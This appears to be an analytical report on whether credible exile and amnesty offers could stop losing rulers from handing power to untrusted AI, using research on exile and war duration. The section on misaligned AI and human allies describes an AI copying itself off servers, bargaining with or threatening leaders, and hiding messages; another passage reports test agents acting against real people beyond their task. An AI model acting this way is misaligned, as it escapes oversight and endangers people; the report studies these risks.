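# Exile, Amnesty and Off-Ramps as Ways to Keep Desperate Leaders from Empowering Untrusted AI

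## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Exile, amnesty and other safe exits let a ruler give up power, or abandon a losing course, without facing the worst personal consequences. Governments and mediators have long used them to end wars and dictatorships. A newer proposal would use them to prevent reckless AI enlistment, which means giving an AI system real power in order to avoid defeat, without good reason to trust it. A leader who expects death or prison after defeat has little left to lose, and so might hand weapons, computer networks or military decisions to such a system.

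Suppose a ruler is about three weeks from losing a civil war. Rebels hold the roads into the capital, officers are deserting, and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for atrocity crimes, has issued an arrest warrant for the ruler. A neighbouring government has offered a house and a promise of safety, but the promise may not last beyond that country's next election. The ruler could fight on, but would probably end up dead or in prison. The ruler could also accept a plan that might save the regime, proposed by a small technical staff that has obtained a powerful AI model. The model would run cyber operations against the rebels' foreign backers and fly the remaining drones, with nobody approving individual strikes because too few officers remain to do it. The staff cannot tell whether the model will follow its orders or ever give back control.

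Political scientists call this kind of choice "gambling for resurrection," which means taking a risky course with poor average results because it offers the only chance of avoiding ruin.

### The argument in five premises

1. Some leaders gamble because defeat would ruin them personally. A leader's post-tenure fate, meaning what happens after the loss of power, ranges from quiet retirement to execution, and the premise is that fear of the bad end of that range changes decisions in wartime. See *Has international prosecution closed off exile?* and *Do International Criminal Court warrants prolong wars?*, and, for leaders who fight on for other reasons, *When the leader's own safety is not what is at stake*.
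2. AI will offer such a gamble. For this to hold, an AI system must look strong enough to rescue a regime, and a failing regime must be able to get it. See *Keeping powerful AI from failing regimes*.
3. The worst costs of the gamble fall on outsiders. A ruler who expects to die anyway loses little more if the AI system escapes control, while neighbouring countries, and possibly everyone else, could lose a great deal. See *When a safe exit outweighs a gamble on AI*.
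4. A credible safe exit makes the gamble less attractive. See the same section for the comparison, *Taylor, Assad and Maduro* for real offers, *How an exit guarantee can be made to last* for the word "credible", and *Whether offering exits rewards atrocity and blackmail* for the price.
5. Denial and monitoring cover the leaders whom exits do not reach. Denial means keeping a dangerous capability out of an actor's hands, as distinct from changing what the actor wants. See *Keeping powerful AI from failing regimes* and *Identifying desperate leaders in advance*.

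The reasoning may also apply to the ruler's subordinates (*Amnesty for officials and soldiers who abandon a leader*) and to governments in a confrontation with each other (*Face-saving exits in crises between states*).

If rulers fight on out of conviction rather than fear, offers of exile achieve little, but denying them capable AI still helps. If weak regimes cannot get capable AI, offering their leaders a way out may still be worthwhile to shorten wars, but AI gives no extra reason to do so.

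The link between a leader's personal fate and gambling comes from research on civil war. *The Price of Justice*, by the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, argues that international prosecution removes the possibility of safe exile for leaders who presided over mass atrocities and so risk an international trial. Leaders who would once have fled abroad then have reason to cling to power and gamble for resurrection, which in that research means more fighting. That a ruler in the same position would gamble on an AI system is an inference, and it depends on both premises.

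### Exile, amnesty, immunity, pardon and off-ramp

Discussions of safe exits often run these five terms together, although they protect a leader from different things.

| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exile | A leader gives up power and lives in another country | Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii |
| Amnesty | A legal measure bars prosecution of certain people for past acts, or cancels liability already established | A 2007 peace agreement in Côte d'Ivoire provided for an amnesty covering national-security crimes arising from the conflict |
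| Immunity | An office shields its holder from the courts of other states | In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled against a Belgian arrest warrant for a man who was Congo's foreign minister when Belgium issued it |
| Pardon | An official act spares a convicted person some or all of the sentence, and the conviction stands | South Korea's president pardoned the former military ruler Chun Doo-hwan in 1997 |
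| Off-ramp | A leader or state can stop a losing course at a bearable cost, including the cost in reputation | The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962 after the United States pledged not to invade |

This report takes its definitions of amnesty, immunity and pardon from OHCHR's *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2009), a guide from the UN human rights office for staff who deal with draft amnesties. Governments use the words more loosely, and some have called laws "pardons" that were amnesties by these definitions. "Off-ramp" is a diplomatic term, not a legal one. It is the broadest of the five terms, since it can mean exile or even a ceasefire that leaves the ruler in office.

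Exile changes where a leader lives but not the leader's legal liability. For decades, moving abroad was protection enough. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, lists Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti on the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda in a Saudi villa alongside Marcos, and calls exile in that period a "golden parachute". The value of exile depends on the host government, which can later withdraw its protection.

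Unlike exile, an amnesty changes the leader's legal position at home but leaves the leader within reach of former enemies. It does not bind foreign courts or the ICC, and the legislature that grants it may take it back, as Argentina's Congress did in 2003 when it annulled amnesty laws from the 1980s. An amnesty also covers only what happened before its adoption because, according to OHCHR, protecting future conduct would invite people to break the law. In the hypothetical, this limit could be useful to everyone except the ruler, since an amnesty already in force would cover the war so far but not an AI-run attack launched the following week.

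Immunity gives the least help to a leader thinking of leaving. A head of state's personal immunity from foreign courts generally ends when they leave office, so it gives them a reason to stay. The International Court of Justice has held that, even while this immunity lasts, it can bar prosecution without removing criminal responsibility. A pardon in the strict sense comes only after a conviction, so a ruler who relied on one would first have to stand trial.

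The broader term "exit guarantee" covers any promise meant to protect a leader after leaving office, at home or abroad. Under UN policy, a peace agreement that the UN endorses cannot promise amnesty for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity or gross violations of human rights. The rule most restricts what can be offered to leaders responsible for such crimes, who have the most to fear from losing and whom the proposal most needs to reach.

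### Could a misaligned AI gain power through human allies?

The AI literature usually describes this worry from the AI's side rather than the ruler's. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, set out one detailed version in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (June 2023). He assumed that AI systems had become misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend, and had already broken the software controls on their behaviour. They would still lack factories, robots and weapons of their own, and one way to get them would be to bargain.

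A misaligned system could copy itself off its developer's servers and approach governments that had fallen behind in AI. Shulman named North Korea as a state on bad terms with the rest of the world, and China and Russia as great powers that might also listen. The system would offer technology that let the country catch up, in return for physical infrastructure and for workers to build robots or server farms under its control. Because neither side could fully trust the other, the system might first offer something whose benefit the government could check at once. It could also point out that another government might accept if this one refused.

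Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. He thought it more likely that the AI would pose as a human criminal group wanting to rent servers. Shulman answered that the AI could offer a government arguments as well as goods. It might give up little by treating an ally well afterwards, so a promise to do so would not be absurd. It could also make threats, and with enough stolen information it might threaten to assassinate a particular leader.

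Patel's objection is a good one against a stable government with a future to protect, but it is weaker against a ruler who expects to be dead within the month. Earlier in the conversation, Shulman said that people whom an AI threatens with biological weapons may accept promises that could be false if they otherwise face certain death. Applying this to a losing dictator is an inference, since Shulman was discussing states that lag in technology, not rulers close to defeat. The assassination threat also limits the proposal, because an AI system able to find and kill a leader anywhere could make even a secure leader desperate, and exile would not protect them.

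Shulman cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico as historical support. Local peoples hostile to the Aztecs made up the overwhelming majority of the force that overthrew the empire, and the Spaniards later subjugated those allies too. Patel added the example of the East India Company, which sided with one Indian kingdom against another. These cases show that a faction may strengthen an outsider who will later dominate it, but because the outsiders were human, they provide little evidence of how likely a government is to strike such a bargain with a machine.

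Without a government behind them, AI systems would struggle to gain bargaining power that did not rest on someone's good intentions, because they have no territory, power stations or weapons of their own. Dealing only with other AI systems would still have some advantages for a misaligned AI. Shulman thought AI systems could coordinate unnoticed, for instance through encrypted messages or information hidden in public web pages. In a deal with humans, a single system that sided with a government could expose the rest. An established government would be a sounder partner than a collapsing one because it could back its promises with courts, though the collapsing one might accept worse terms. This reasoning is based on incentives, and no observed case supports it.

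*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, concerns a different danger, that of people using AI to seize power. It describes three routes: leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person, have systems built with secret loyalties, or keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. In the main version of each route, the danger comes from the person the AI obeys. An offer of exile would not reduce that danger, because a president with a good chance of lasting power is not desperate.

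The two dangers can combine. Forethought notes that plotters might unknowingly use a deceptively misaligned system, one that behaves well until it can act on its own aims. Their coup might succeed for a while, until the system took power itself. Forethought adds that people are less likely to use a system that is obviously misaligned, but this is less reassuring about a ruler who has no other options than about plotters who do. Forethought also observes that even dictators depend on other people to keep them in power, and that AI could end this dependence. That prospect would appeal early to a ruler whose army is deserting.

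### Why current AI counts as untrusted

An AI system is "untrusted" if nobody can give good reasons to expect it to behave as intended with the power in question, whether or not it has been shown to be hostile. A model may be reliable enough to write software and still be untrusted with a fleet of armed drones.

Current systems qualify as untrusted by that standard. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before release. Overseers therefore rely on catching bad behaviour as it happens, commonly by having one AI model monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make such monitoring work and found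 many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. A few days earlier, the institute had written to the British prime minister about current safety techniques, saying there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes such a failure in one of the institute's own cyber tests, in which agents had internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work. A besieged regime would lack the time and staff for such precautions.

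Opinion on present models is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post that began as a document for colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned" and worried instead about future ones. That judgement is a year old and covers models as their developers released them. A losing regime might be running a stolen copy, or one without its safeguards, on a task that no developer had prepared it for.

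### Has any losing regime done this?

A search of news coverage in early December 2026 found no case of a losing regime giving an AI system this kind of power. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because one search can miss cases and a regime that had done it would have reasons to keep it secret.

The closest material, Joshua Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), concerns a strong state. Keating discusses an incident involving AI in the US military during the war with Iran and concludes that keeping a human in charge of the final decision offers less protection than people assume. If that is true of a well-staffed military, it is likely to be truer of one that is falling apart. But American leaders were not facing death or prison if the war went badly, so the incident is not evidence of what a ruler who feared either would do with AI. The evidence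 about that fear comes from wars and collapsing regimes in which advanced AI played no part.

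## When a safe exit outweighs a gamble on AI

The idea that a losing leader has reason to gamble comes from research on how citizens control their leaders. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, studied a chief executive who knows much more than the public about whether a foreign intervention will succeed. Citizens cannot easily tell bad judgement from bad luck, so they go by results and threaten to remove a leader whose war goes badly. This threat discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but once a war is going badly enough, it encourages them to gamble. Even a small defeat would remove the leader from office, so risking a larger one does not make removal more likely, and an unlikely victory might still save the job.

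Suppose a president who makes peace now is certain to lose office. Fighting on brings a one-in-five chance of a victory that would keep the president in office and a four-in-five chance of a much worse defeat. The country may be far better off with peace, but the president does better by fighting on, because the extra harm from a worse defeat falls on other people.

In this example the president fears only the loss of office, but what happens afterwards matters too. In *War and Punishment*, the political scientist H. E. Goemans (2000) argued that leaders' likely fate after losing office, rather than the chance of losing it, explains why Germany and Russia kept fighting in the First World War after their leaders had realised they were losing. Democracies tend to cut their losses to satisfy the public, and harsh dictatorships do so to avoid being overthrown by enemies at home. Between them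 are regimes that shut much of the population out of power without fully repressing it. Goemans argued that leaders of these regimes expect severe punishment at home for even a moderate defeat, so they have little to lose from a worse one and sometimes raise their war aims as their prospects decline. On this account, they can be more likely to gamble than more brutal rulers are.

### Germany's submarine gamble of 1917

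In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) used the participants' own words to trace one such gamble. By the end of 1916, Germany's political and military leaders agreed that the country could not hold out much longer. They also feared a peace without territory or reparations, because the public would have made great sacrifices and received only higher taxes, which the leaders expected to end in revolution.

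Unrestricted submarine warfare (sinking merchant ships without warning) might force Britain to negotiate, but it would probably also bring the United States into the war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed it as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty answered by asking where he expected Germany to be by autumn without the submarines. By then, it argued, exhaustion would force Germany to beg for peace.

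Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg summed up a planning meeting on 8 January 1917 by saying, "We count upon war with America." The government approved the campaign the next day, and in April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war. Some of the evidence comes from memoirs that the defeated leaders published after 1918, when they had reputations to protect, but Hindenburg's summary dates from the meeting.

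In this case, leaders knowingly chose a weapon that could make defeat much worse, because they expected to be ruined without it. A ruler might choose an untrusted AI system for the same reason, although that is an inference. Unlike the submarines, the AI could also turn on the government that deployed it.

### What happens to leaders who lose power

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) compares what happened to leaders after regular and irregular exits from office, using records of those who held power between 1919 and 2003. An exit is regular if it follows the country's own rules, as when a leader loses an election or reaches a term limit, and irregular if it breaks them, usually through a coup, a revolt, an assassination or defeat in a civil war. About 8% of leaders who left regularly suffered exile, jail or death within a year, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly.

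| Manner of leaving | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Jail | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,298 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Irregular | 473 | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |

The 80% figure counts exile as a punishment, although the proposal offers it as the way out. Exile makes up about half of that figure, so only about 40% of the leaders who left irregularly went to jail or died. The count also stops after one year, so a leader who fled abroad and went to prison three years later is counted as an exile. It doesn't separate leaders who negotiated their departure from those who fled. The figures show that many losing leaders got away alive, but they cannot show how reliable a promise of exile is.

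The same data weaken the simplest version of the gambling argument, in which a leader at risk of removal is no worse off after losing a war. Goemans found that defeat in war greatly increased the risk of irregular removal. For leaders of mixed regimes (neither full democracies nor full autocracies) who had come to power irregularly, the estimated risk of irregular removal within a year was 15% if they stayed at peace and 37% if they started a war and lost it. Goemans concluded that such findings refute Downs and Rocke's mechanism.

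That conclusion goes too far for the rulers who matter here. A leader with a 15% risk of a coup clearly has something to lose from a failed war, but one who is already 90% likely to be dead or in prison by next month has very little. The argument still holds for rulers close to ruin, a much smaller group than insecure rulers in general.

If leaders gamble because they fear what will happen to them after they lose office, a milder fate should make them readier to settle. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) supports this with a formal model of bargaining, in which leaders concede more to avoid war when losing office is less punitive. Applying this research to AI requires comparing the exit with the gamble of empowering an untrusted AI.

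### Comparing exile with a gamble on AI

Consider again the ruler who is three weeks from losing a civil war. Let keeping power be worth V, ruin 0, and safe exile E, which lies somewhere between them. The promise of exile holds with probability r, and if it fails the ruler is ruined, so accepting it is worth rE. Enlisting AI leaves the ruler in power with probability w and otherwise ends in ruin, so the gamble is worth wV. The ruler leaves only if

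rE > wV

The probability w already accounts for the risk that the AI turns on the leader. If an AI system has a 50% chance of defeating the rebels and, if it succeeds, a 30% chance of refusing to give back control, w is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35.

Suppose V is 100 and E is 40, so the ruler values safe exile two-fifths as much as staying in power, and that the ruler has a 10% chance of winning without AI. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any real ruler.

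| The alternative to exile | w | Value to the ruler | Reliability that exile needs (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight on without AI | 0.10 | 10 | Above 0.25 |
| Enlist an AI system weakened by denial | 0.20 | 20 | Above 0.50 |
| Enlist the AI system on offer | 0.35 | 35 | Above 0.875 |
| Enlist a stronger AI system | 0.50 | 50 | Even certainty is not enough |

Without AI, the ruler should accept any promise of exile that has more than a one-in-four chance of holding, because it beats fighting on. The AI system on offer raises that threshold to 87.5%, since the gamble is now worth 35 and certain exile is worth 40. Exile that holds 70% of the time is worth only 28, so the ruler gambles. With the stronger system, the gamble is worth 50, and the ruler would turn down even certain exile.

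Denial helps by lowering w (see *Keeping powerful AI from failing regimes*). If it cuts w from 0.35 to 0.2, the break-even reliability falls to 0.5, and the promise that holds 70% of the time is now reliable enough. Partial denial would not be enough without an exile offer, because the ruler would still prefer a weakened AI system, worth 20, to fighting on without AI, worth 10. The value of r depends on the host government, the courts and the other factors covered in *How an exit guarantee can be made to last*.

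A ruler who cares only about personal survival ignores harm to outsiders. Suppose the technical staff propose two plans. The first gives the ruler a 35% chance of survival, and if it fails, the rebels take the capital. The second gives a 36% chance, and if it fails, an AI system spreads out of control through the networks of neighbouring countries. The ruler will choose the second plan, because both failures are worth 0 to someone who does not survive them.

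Such a ruler cares about the AI's untrustworthiness only as a personal threat. Convincing evidence that the AI would depose whoever empowered it would lower w and could change even a wholly selfish ruler's mind, but evidence that it would harm foreigners would not.

Outsiders may decline to offer a better exit even when they have much at stake, as Britain did in 1916. Goemans and Fey found that British leaders knew about the submarine threat when the prime minister, David Lloyd George, announced peace terms that Germany's rulers could not accept, including the removal of the Prussian military leadership from power. British leaders were confident of eventual victory and could keep working-class support by extending the vote, so they had little need to prevent the gamble by offering better terms.

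In Goemans and Fey's formal model, the winning side makes an acceptable offer only if the war's outcome affects its own leader's political survival more than the losing leader's. Rebels about to take a capital may likewise see no reason to offer the ruler an exit, even though neighbouring countries would bear much of the risk from the AI. The neighbours would then have to provide one themselves.

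The comparison also assumes that a ruler who gambles and loses can no longer leave. Idi Amin's case casts doubt on this. In 1978 Amin faced a revolt in the Ugandan army and sent soldiers into Tanzania after the rebels. A former president of Uganda, quoted by Goemans, called the invasion a "desperate measure". Amin lost the war and still retired to Saudi Arabia. If certain exile remained available after a failed AI gamble, the gamble would be worth 35 + 0.65 × 40, or 61, well above the 40 for leaving now. That is an upper limit, because the ruler might not live to use the offer. An offer of exile discourages reckless AI enlistment only if the ruler expects to lose the offer by enlisting the AI.

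### Leaders who judge the odds differently

The ruler acts on an estimate of w, which may be far off. A ruler who believes that an AI system has a 50% chance of saving the regime will refuse an exile worth 40, even if the real chance is 20%. The staff proposing the plan have reason to exaggerate the chance, since they may face prison too. Denial is then less useful than the table suggests, because an overconfident ruler might enlist a poor system without noticing that it is poor. A weaker system should at least do less damage.

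Leaders can also gamble without being overconfident. In 1917 the German navy promised that its submarine campaign would weaken Britain before American forces could arrive. General Erich Ludendorff backed the campaign but did not expect it to defeat Britain. He hoped only that a shortage of shipping would make Britain ready to negotiate.

Rulers may also dislike a certain loss so much that they take a bad bet to avoid it. This is a central claim of prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A ruler who treats being in power as normal will see exile as a certain loss of 60. When w is 0.35, the AI gamble is a 65% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 65, so exile is slightly better. But if losing all 100 feels only 1.5 times as bad as losing 60, the gamble feels 0.65 ×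 1.5, or 0.975, times as bad as exile, and the ruler prefers it.

The same theory can also predict that a ruler will choose exile. A ruler who has already accepted the loss of power may see safe exile as a gain, and people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble. A ruler who rejects an offer of exile a month before the capital falls might therefore accept it a week before, if the AI system is not running by then.

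Losing rulers may take risks because of how they perceive losses, or simply because they want to stay in office. Goemans and Fey derived a similar pattern from the wish to stay in office alone, with leaders seeking risk when their prospects are bad and avoiding it when they are good, so risk-taking by a losing ruler does not show that psychology is the cause. If the cause is how the ruler perceives losses, the timing and presentation of an offer could change the decision, but if it is the ruler's actual position, the offer itself has to improve.

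Misunderstandings between the two sides can lead a ruler to reject even a good offer. A promise that would hold 95% of the time is worth 38, more than the gamble at 35. But if the ruler thinks it will hold only 60% of the time, it is worth only 24 to them, and they gamble. The ruler might also take false hope from the offer, reading it as a sign that the other side doubts it will win.

Outsiders can misjudge the ruler too. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the United States unintentionally provoked Japan into war in 1941, which would make the attack on Pearl Harbor partly a result of miscalculation. Goemans and Fey suggest the attack may have been a deliberate gamble like Germany's. If Sagan is right, pressure meant to make a regime back down can instead push it into a gamble.

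Some leaders may hardly compare their options. Tierney (2024), in *The Iron Dice*, argues that autocrats facing a disaster of their own making are especially prone to fatalism, the belief that events are beyond their control. A fatalistic ruler might ignore an offer of exile because leaving seems pointless, but might also see no point in an AI rescue plan. It is therefore unclear whether fatalism makes rulers more likely to enlist AI recklessly.

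### Leaders who value power for itself

A leader can judge every probability correctly and still refuse to leave office if they place little value on a safe life without power. Instead of the submarine campaign, Germany's rulers could have accepted a poor peace and offered workers political reform, as Britain's leaders were preparing to do, but they would not share power. Goemans and Fey quote a historian who judged that most of the regime's beneficiaries feared losing their privileges at least as much as military defeat.

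Democratic leaders are a useful test because most can expect a safe retirement. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) presents a formal model in which democratic leaders generally avoid international disputes but gamble for resurrection when their risk of removal rises. This result is theoretical, and a dispute is a much smaller gamble than handing a war to an untrusted AI system. Still, the result suggests that safety after leaving office is not always enough to prevent gambling.

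A host government can raise E with money, a comfortable house and protection for the ruler's family, but it cannot offer the ruler a country to govern. Leaders who fear for their ethnic or religious group pose a similar problem, because their own safety abroad does not protect the people they leave behind (see *When the leader's own safety is not what is at stake*). If safe exile is worth only 20 to a ruler, even a perfect promise works only if w is below 0.2, and a promise that holds 70% of the time works only if w is below 0.14. Denial would then have to leave the ruler barely better off using the AI system than fighting on without it.

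## Has international prosecution closed off exile?

A ruler choosing between exile and a gamble on AI has to judge how long a host country's promise of safety will last. For much of the twentieth century, even rulers responsible for mass killing could expect it to last for life. Idi Amin had presided over the killing of about 300,000 people by 1979, when Ugandan rebels and Tanzanian troops were closing in on his capital, Kampala. Krcmaric's *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) recounts that Amin and his family flew out before the city fell and, after a brief stop in Libya, settled in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, where he spent much of his time at the city's finer hotels.

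Foreign governments arranged some of these departures. In 1986 the United States flew Ferdinand Marcos out of the Philippines after a rigged election, to prevent a massive crackdown on protesters. The same year, French and American diplomats talked Jean-Claude Duvalier into leaving Haiti. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch's *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* found that 52 countries had taken in at least one dictator since 1946. The United States, Britain and France were among the most common destinations, and many dictators from developing countries went to their country's former colonial power.

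Some later rulers did not leave. West African diplomats urged Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire to go into exile, but he held out until opposition forces captured him in 2011. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought on until rebels killed him that same year. Krcmaric attributes the difference from earlier rulers mainly to the growing risk of trial abroad.

### What changed in 1998

In July 1998 a conference in Rome adopted the treaty that founded the ICC. In October British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former military ruler, at the request of a Spanish judge. According to Krcmaric, this was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. Pinochet lived in Chile, not in exile, and had come to London for medical treatment. Britain held him for more than a year and then let him go home on health grounds, so he never stood trial abroad. But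 other rulers had seen that a friendly country might detain them.

The change had begun earlier in the 1990s, when the UN set up temporary tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Krcmaric sees 1998 as the tipping point. His 2015 doctoral dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, identifies Pinochet's arrest as the turning point, while his later book of the same name gives weight to both the arrest and the treaty. The two events were three months apart, so yearly data cannot separate their effects. The distinction matters to anyone trying to make exile safe again, because a promise of restraint from the ICC would not stop a national court from seeking a former leader's arrest, as the Spanish judge did.

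### Why a host might give up its guest

Exile once solved a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because both sides know that one will later gain by breaking it. A losing ruler cannot rely on the opposition's promise of safety, since the opposition will control the police and courts once it takes power. Moving abroad puts the ruler out of the opposition's reach.

In Krcmaric's theory, international prosecution creates the same problem in the host country. The ICC and other international courts have no police force, so they depend on governments to make arrests. Arresting a sitting ruler would usually take a war, because the ruler commands an army and will resist. A ruler in exile has no army, and the host has little reason to fight to protect them. An ousted dictator brings the host few benefits, and even moderate pressure from powerful states can outweigh them. Nigeria, for example,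 handed over the former Liberian president Charles Taylor less than three years after taking him in.

A ruler who is still in power can foresee that a promise of safe exile may not last. Foreign governments may sincerely promise to leave the ruler alone, but once the ruler has gone, they have what they wanted and can start pressing for a trial. Even if there is no arrest warrant yet, prosecutors can seek one later. This makes exile less attractive and gives the ruler more reason to fight on.

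Leaders who have not presided over mass atrocities should still find exile safe, because few governments will press a host to give them up. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fits this prediction. His security forces killed protesters during the 2011 revolution, but far fewer people than died in the mass killings Krcmaric has in mind. France refused him asylum, and Saudi Arabia took him in on condition that he stayed out of politics. A Tunisian court sentenced him to life in prison in his absence, yet he was still in exile when he died of cancer in 2019. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) gives his case as a clear example of a bad exile, but a ruler who expects death or prison might consider eight years of safety a good outcome.

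Whether the theory holds depends heavily on how much a host stands to lose by sheltering a fugitive. In a formal model published in 2006, the political scientist Michael Gilligan concluded that an international court without powers of arrest would not prolong the rule of brutal dictators. The model assumes that hosts can shelter such leaders without penalty, and Krcmaric answers that powerful states can impose one. Both could be right about different hosts, because a country that depends on Western aid has more to lose by sheltering a wanted leader than one already under Western sanctions.

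### Exile and war length before and after 1998

To test the theory, Krcmaric assembled data with one entry for each leader in each year in office, and recorded whether the leader went into exile that year. A leader counts as culpable from the year in which state forces begin a campaign that deliberately kills at least 1,000 noncombatants until the leader leaves office, even if the killing stops sooner. Krcmaric also controlled for other influences on exile, including the intensity of any civil war, attempts to overthrow the government and the country's closeness to the West.

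Krcmaric's theory predicts that culpable leaders, meaning those with atrocities on their record, fled as often as other leaders before 1998 and less often afterwards. Krcmaric (2018) reports this pattern in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* The two groups went into exile at virtually identical rates in the earlier period, but culpable leaders were about six times less likely to do so in the later one. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch report that other leaders kept leaving at about the same rate as before, so a general decline in exile cannot explain the gap.

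Civil wars show a similar break. Krcmaric's dissertation finds no link between a leader's culpability and the length of a war before 1998, but significantly longer wars under culpable leaders after that year. In the book, Krcmaric estimates that this effect halves a war's chance of ending. For example, if a war under another leader had a 20% chance of ending each year, it would last five years on average. Under a culpable leader, the chance would be 10% and the average ten years.

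The loss of exile as an option probably can't explain so large an effect by itself, because few civil wars end with the ruler going into exile. Rulers who fear prosecution may also reject peace deals that would have them step down but stay in the country. Wars fought by culpable leaders may be harder to settle for other reasons, but then it is unclear why the difference appeared only after 1998.

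None of these wars involved a ruler handing power to advanced AI, so the risk has to be inferred. If a ruler who would once have left early now stays longer in a losing war, there is more time for someone to propose a desperate plan that relies on AI.

### Rare exiles, the Cold War and risk-takers

The sixfold difference rests on a small number of people. Kubota and colleagues counted 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014, about two a year worldwide, and only some of them had presided over mass killing. For example, if 12 culpable leaders would have gone into exile after 1998 at the same rate as other leaders, but only two did, the difference would be sixfold. Two more departures would make it threefold. Krcmaric repeated the analysis with a method designed for rare events, which corrects a known bias in the usual estimates but can't make up for having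 so few cases. The evidence suggests a large drop, but its exact size is uncertain.

The end of the Cold War could explain part of the drop. Until about 1990, each superpower had reason to shelter its fallen allies, and the most brutal of them may have had nowhere else to go. If losing that shelter caused the drop, culpable leaders should already have been going into exile less often than others between the fall of the Berlin Wall and Pinochet's arrest. Krcmaric examined 1989 to 1997 separately and found no such gap. This counts against the Cold War explanation but doesn't rule it out, because those nine years contain too few exiles to reveal a modest difference.

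The theory raises a selection problem. If leaders after 1998 knew that atrocities would cost them a safe retirement, those who went ahead anyway may have been unusually fond of risk or unusually determined never to leave, and might have refused exile before 1998 too. Krcmaric tried to account for this by jointly estimating whether a leader begins a mass killing and whether the leader goes into exile, so that a hidden trait affecting both would show up as a correlation between them. The main result held, but the method relies on assumptions about which factors influence the killing without directly influencing exile.

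Selection also affects how well the proposal would work. If today's culpable leaders are mostly risk-takers, many of them will find an AI gamble attractive in itself, and making exile safer will change fewer minds than Krcmaric's results suggest.

Leader-year data also cannot show whether anyone offered a ruler exile. A culpable ruler who faced no serious threat in a given year counts as not having fled, just like one who turned down an offer of exile. Controlling for wars and attempted revolts reduces this problem but does not remove it. Individual cases are better evidence of what rulers turned down and why (see *Taylor, Assad and Maduro*).

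### What happened to 91 leaders in exile

Goemans's figures on leaders' fates cover only the first year after they lost office, but Kubota and colleagues followed their 91 exiles for much longer. Of these exiles, 58% eventually returned home, after an average of about six and a half years, and more than 70% of those who returned had their government's permission. About a third of the exiles faced prosecution at home while they were abroad, 18% received an amnesty, and about a third moved to another host country. Assassins killed only two of them, Juan José Torres of Bolivia and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, both long before 1998.

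Some exiles even regained power. João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau fled to Portugal in 1999 after losing a civil war, received an amnesty in 2005 and won that year's presidential election. Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025), in *Life after exile*, the published account of the dataset, conclude that most exiled leaders return home and resume power. The 2022 figures support a weaker claim. Of the 53 leaders who returned, 58% went back into public office and a further 19% became head of state again. Together they number about 41, most of those who returned but fewer than half of all 91 exiles.

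These numbers are encouraging for a ruler deciding whether to leave. They are less useful for estimating the risk to a culpable leader today, because they combine the decades before and after 1998 and leaders with very different records. The dataset also has no category for extradition to a foreign or international court, which is the main danger in Krcmaric's theory.

Kubota and colleagues do challenge that theory on another point. They scored each exile's average human rights abuse while in office on a five-point scale based on US State Department reports. If prosecution had closed off exile for the worst offenders, later exiles should have cleaner records, but they found no decline in exiles' abusiveness since the late 1990s.

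A sample made up only of exiles cannot show whether culpable leaders have become less likely to flee, because it leaves out those who stayed. Leaders like Gaddafi and Gbagbo, who stayed, are the main evidence for Krcmaric's argument. A researcher also has to know how many culpable leaders could have fled. In the invented figures below, their rate of exile falls to a sixth while the mix of exiles stays the same.

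| | Culpable leaders in danger | Of whom flee | Other leaders in danger | Of whom flee | Culpable share of exiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 60 | 18 (30%) | 25% |
| After 1998 | 40 | 2 (5%) | 20 | 6 (30%) | 25% |

The table also shows why the objection has some force. For the mix of exiles to stay constant, the culpable share of leaders in danger has to rise from a quarter to two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Krcmaric's separate finding that mass killings became rarer after 1998 (see *Whether offering exits rewards atrocity and blackmail*).

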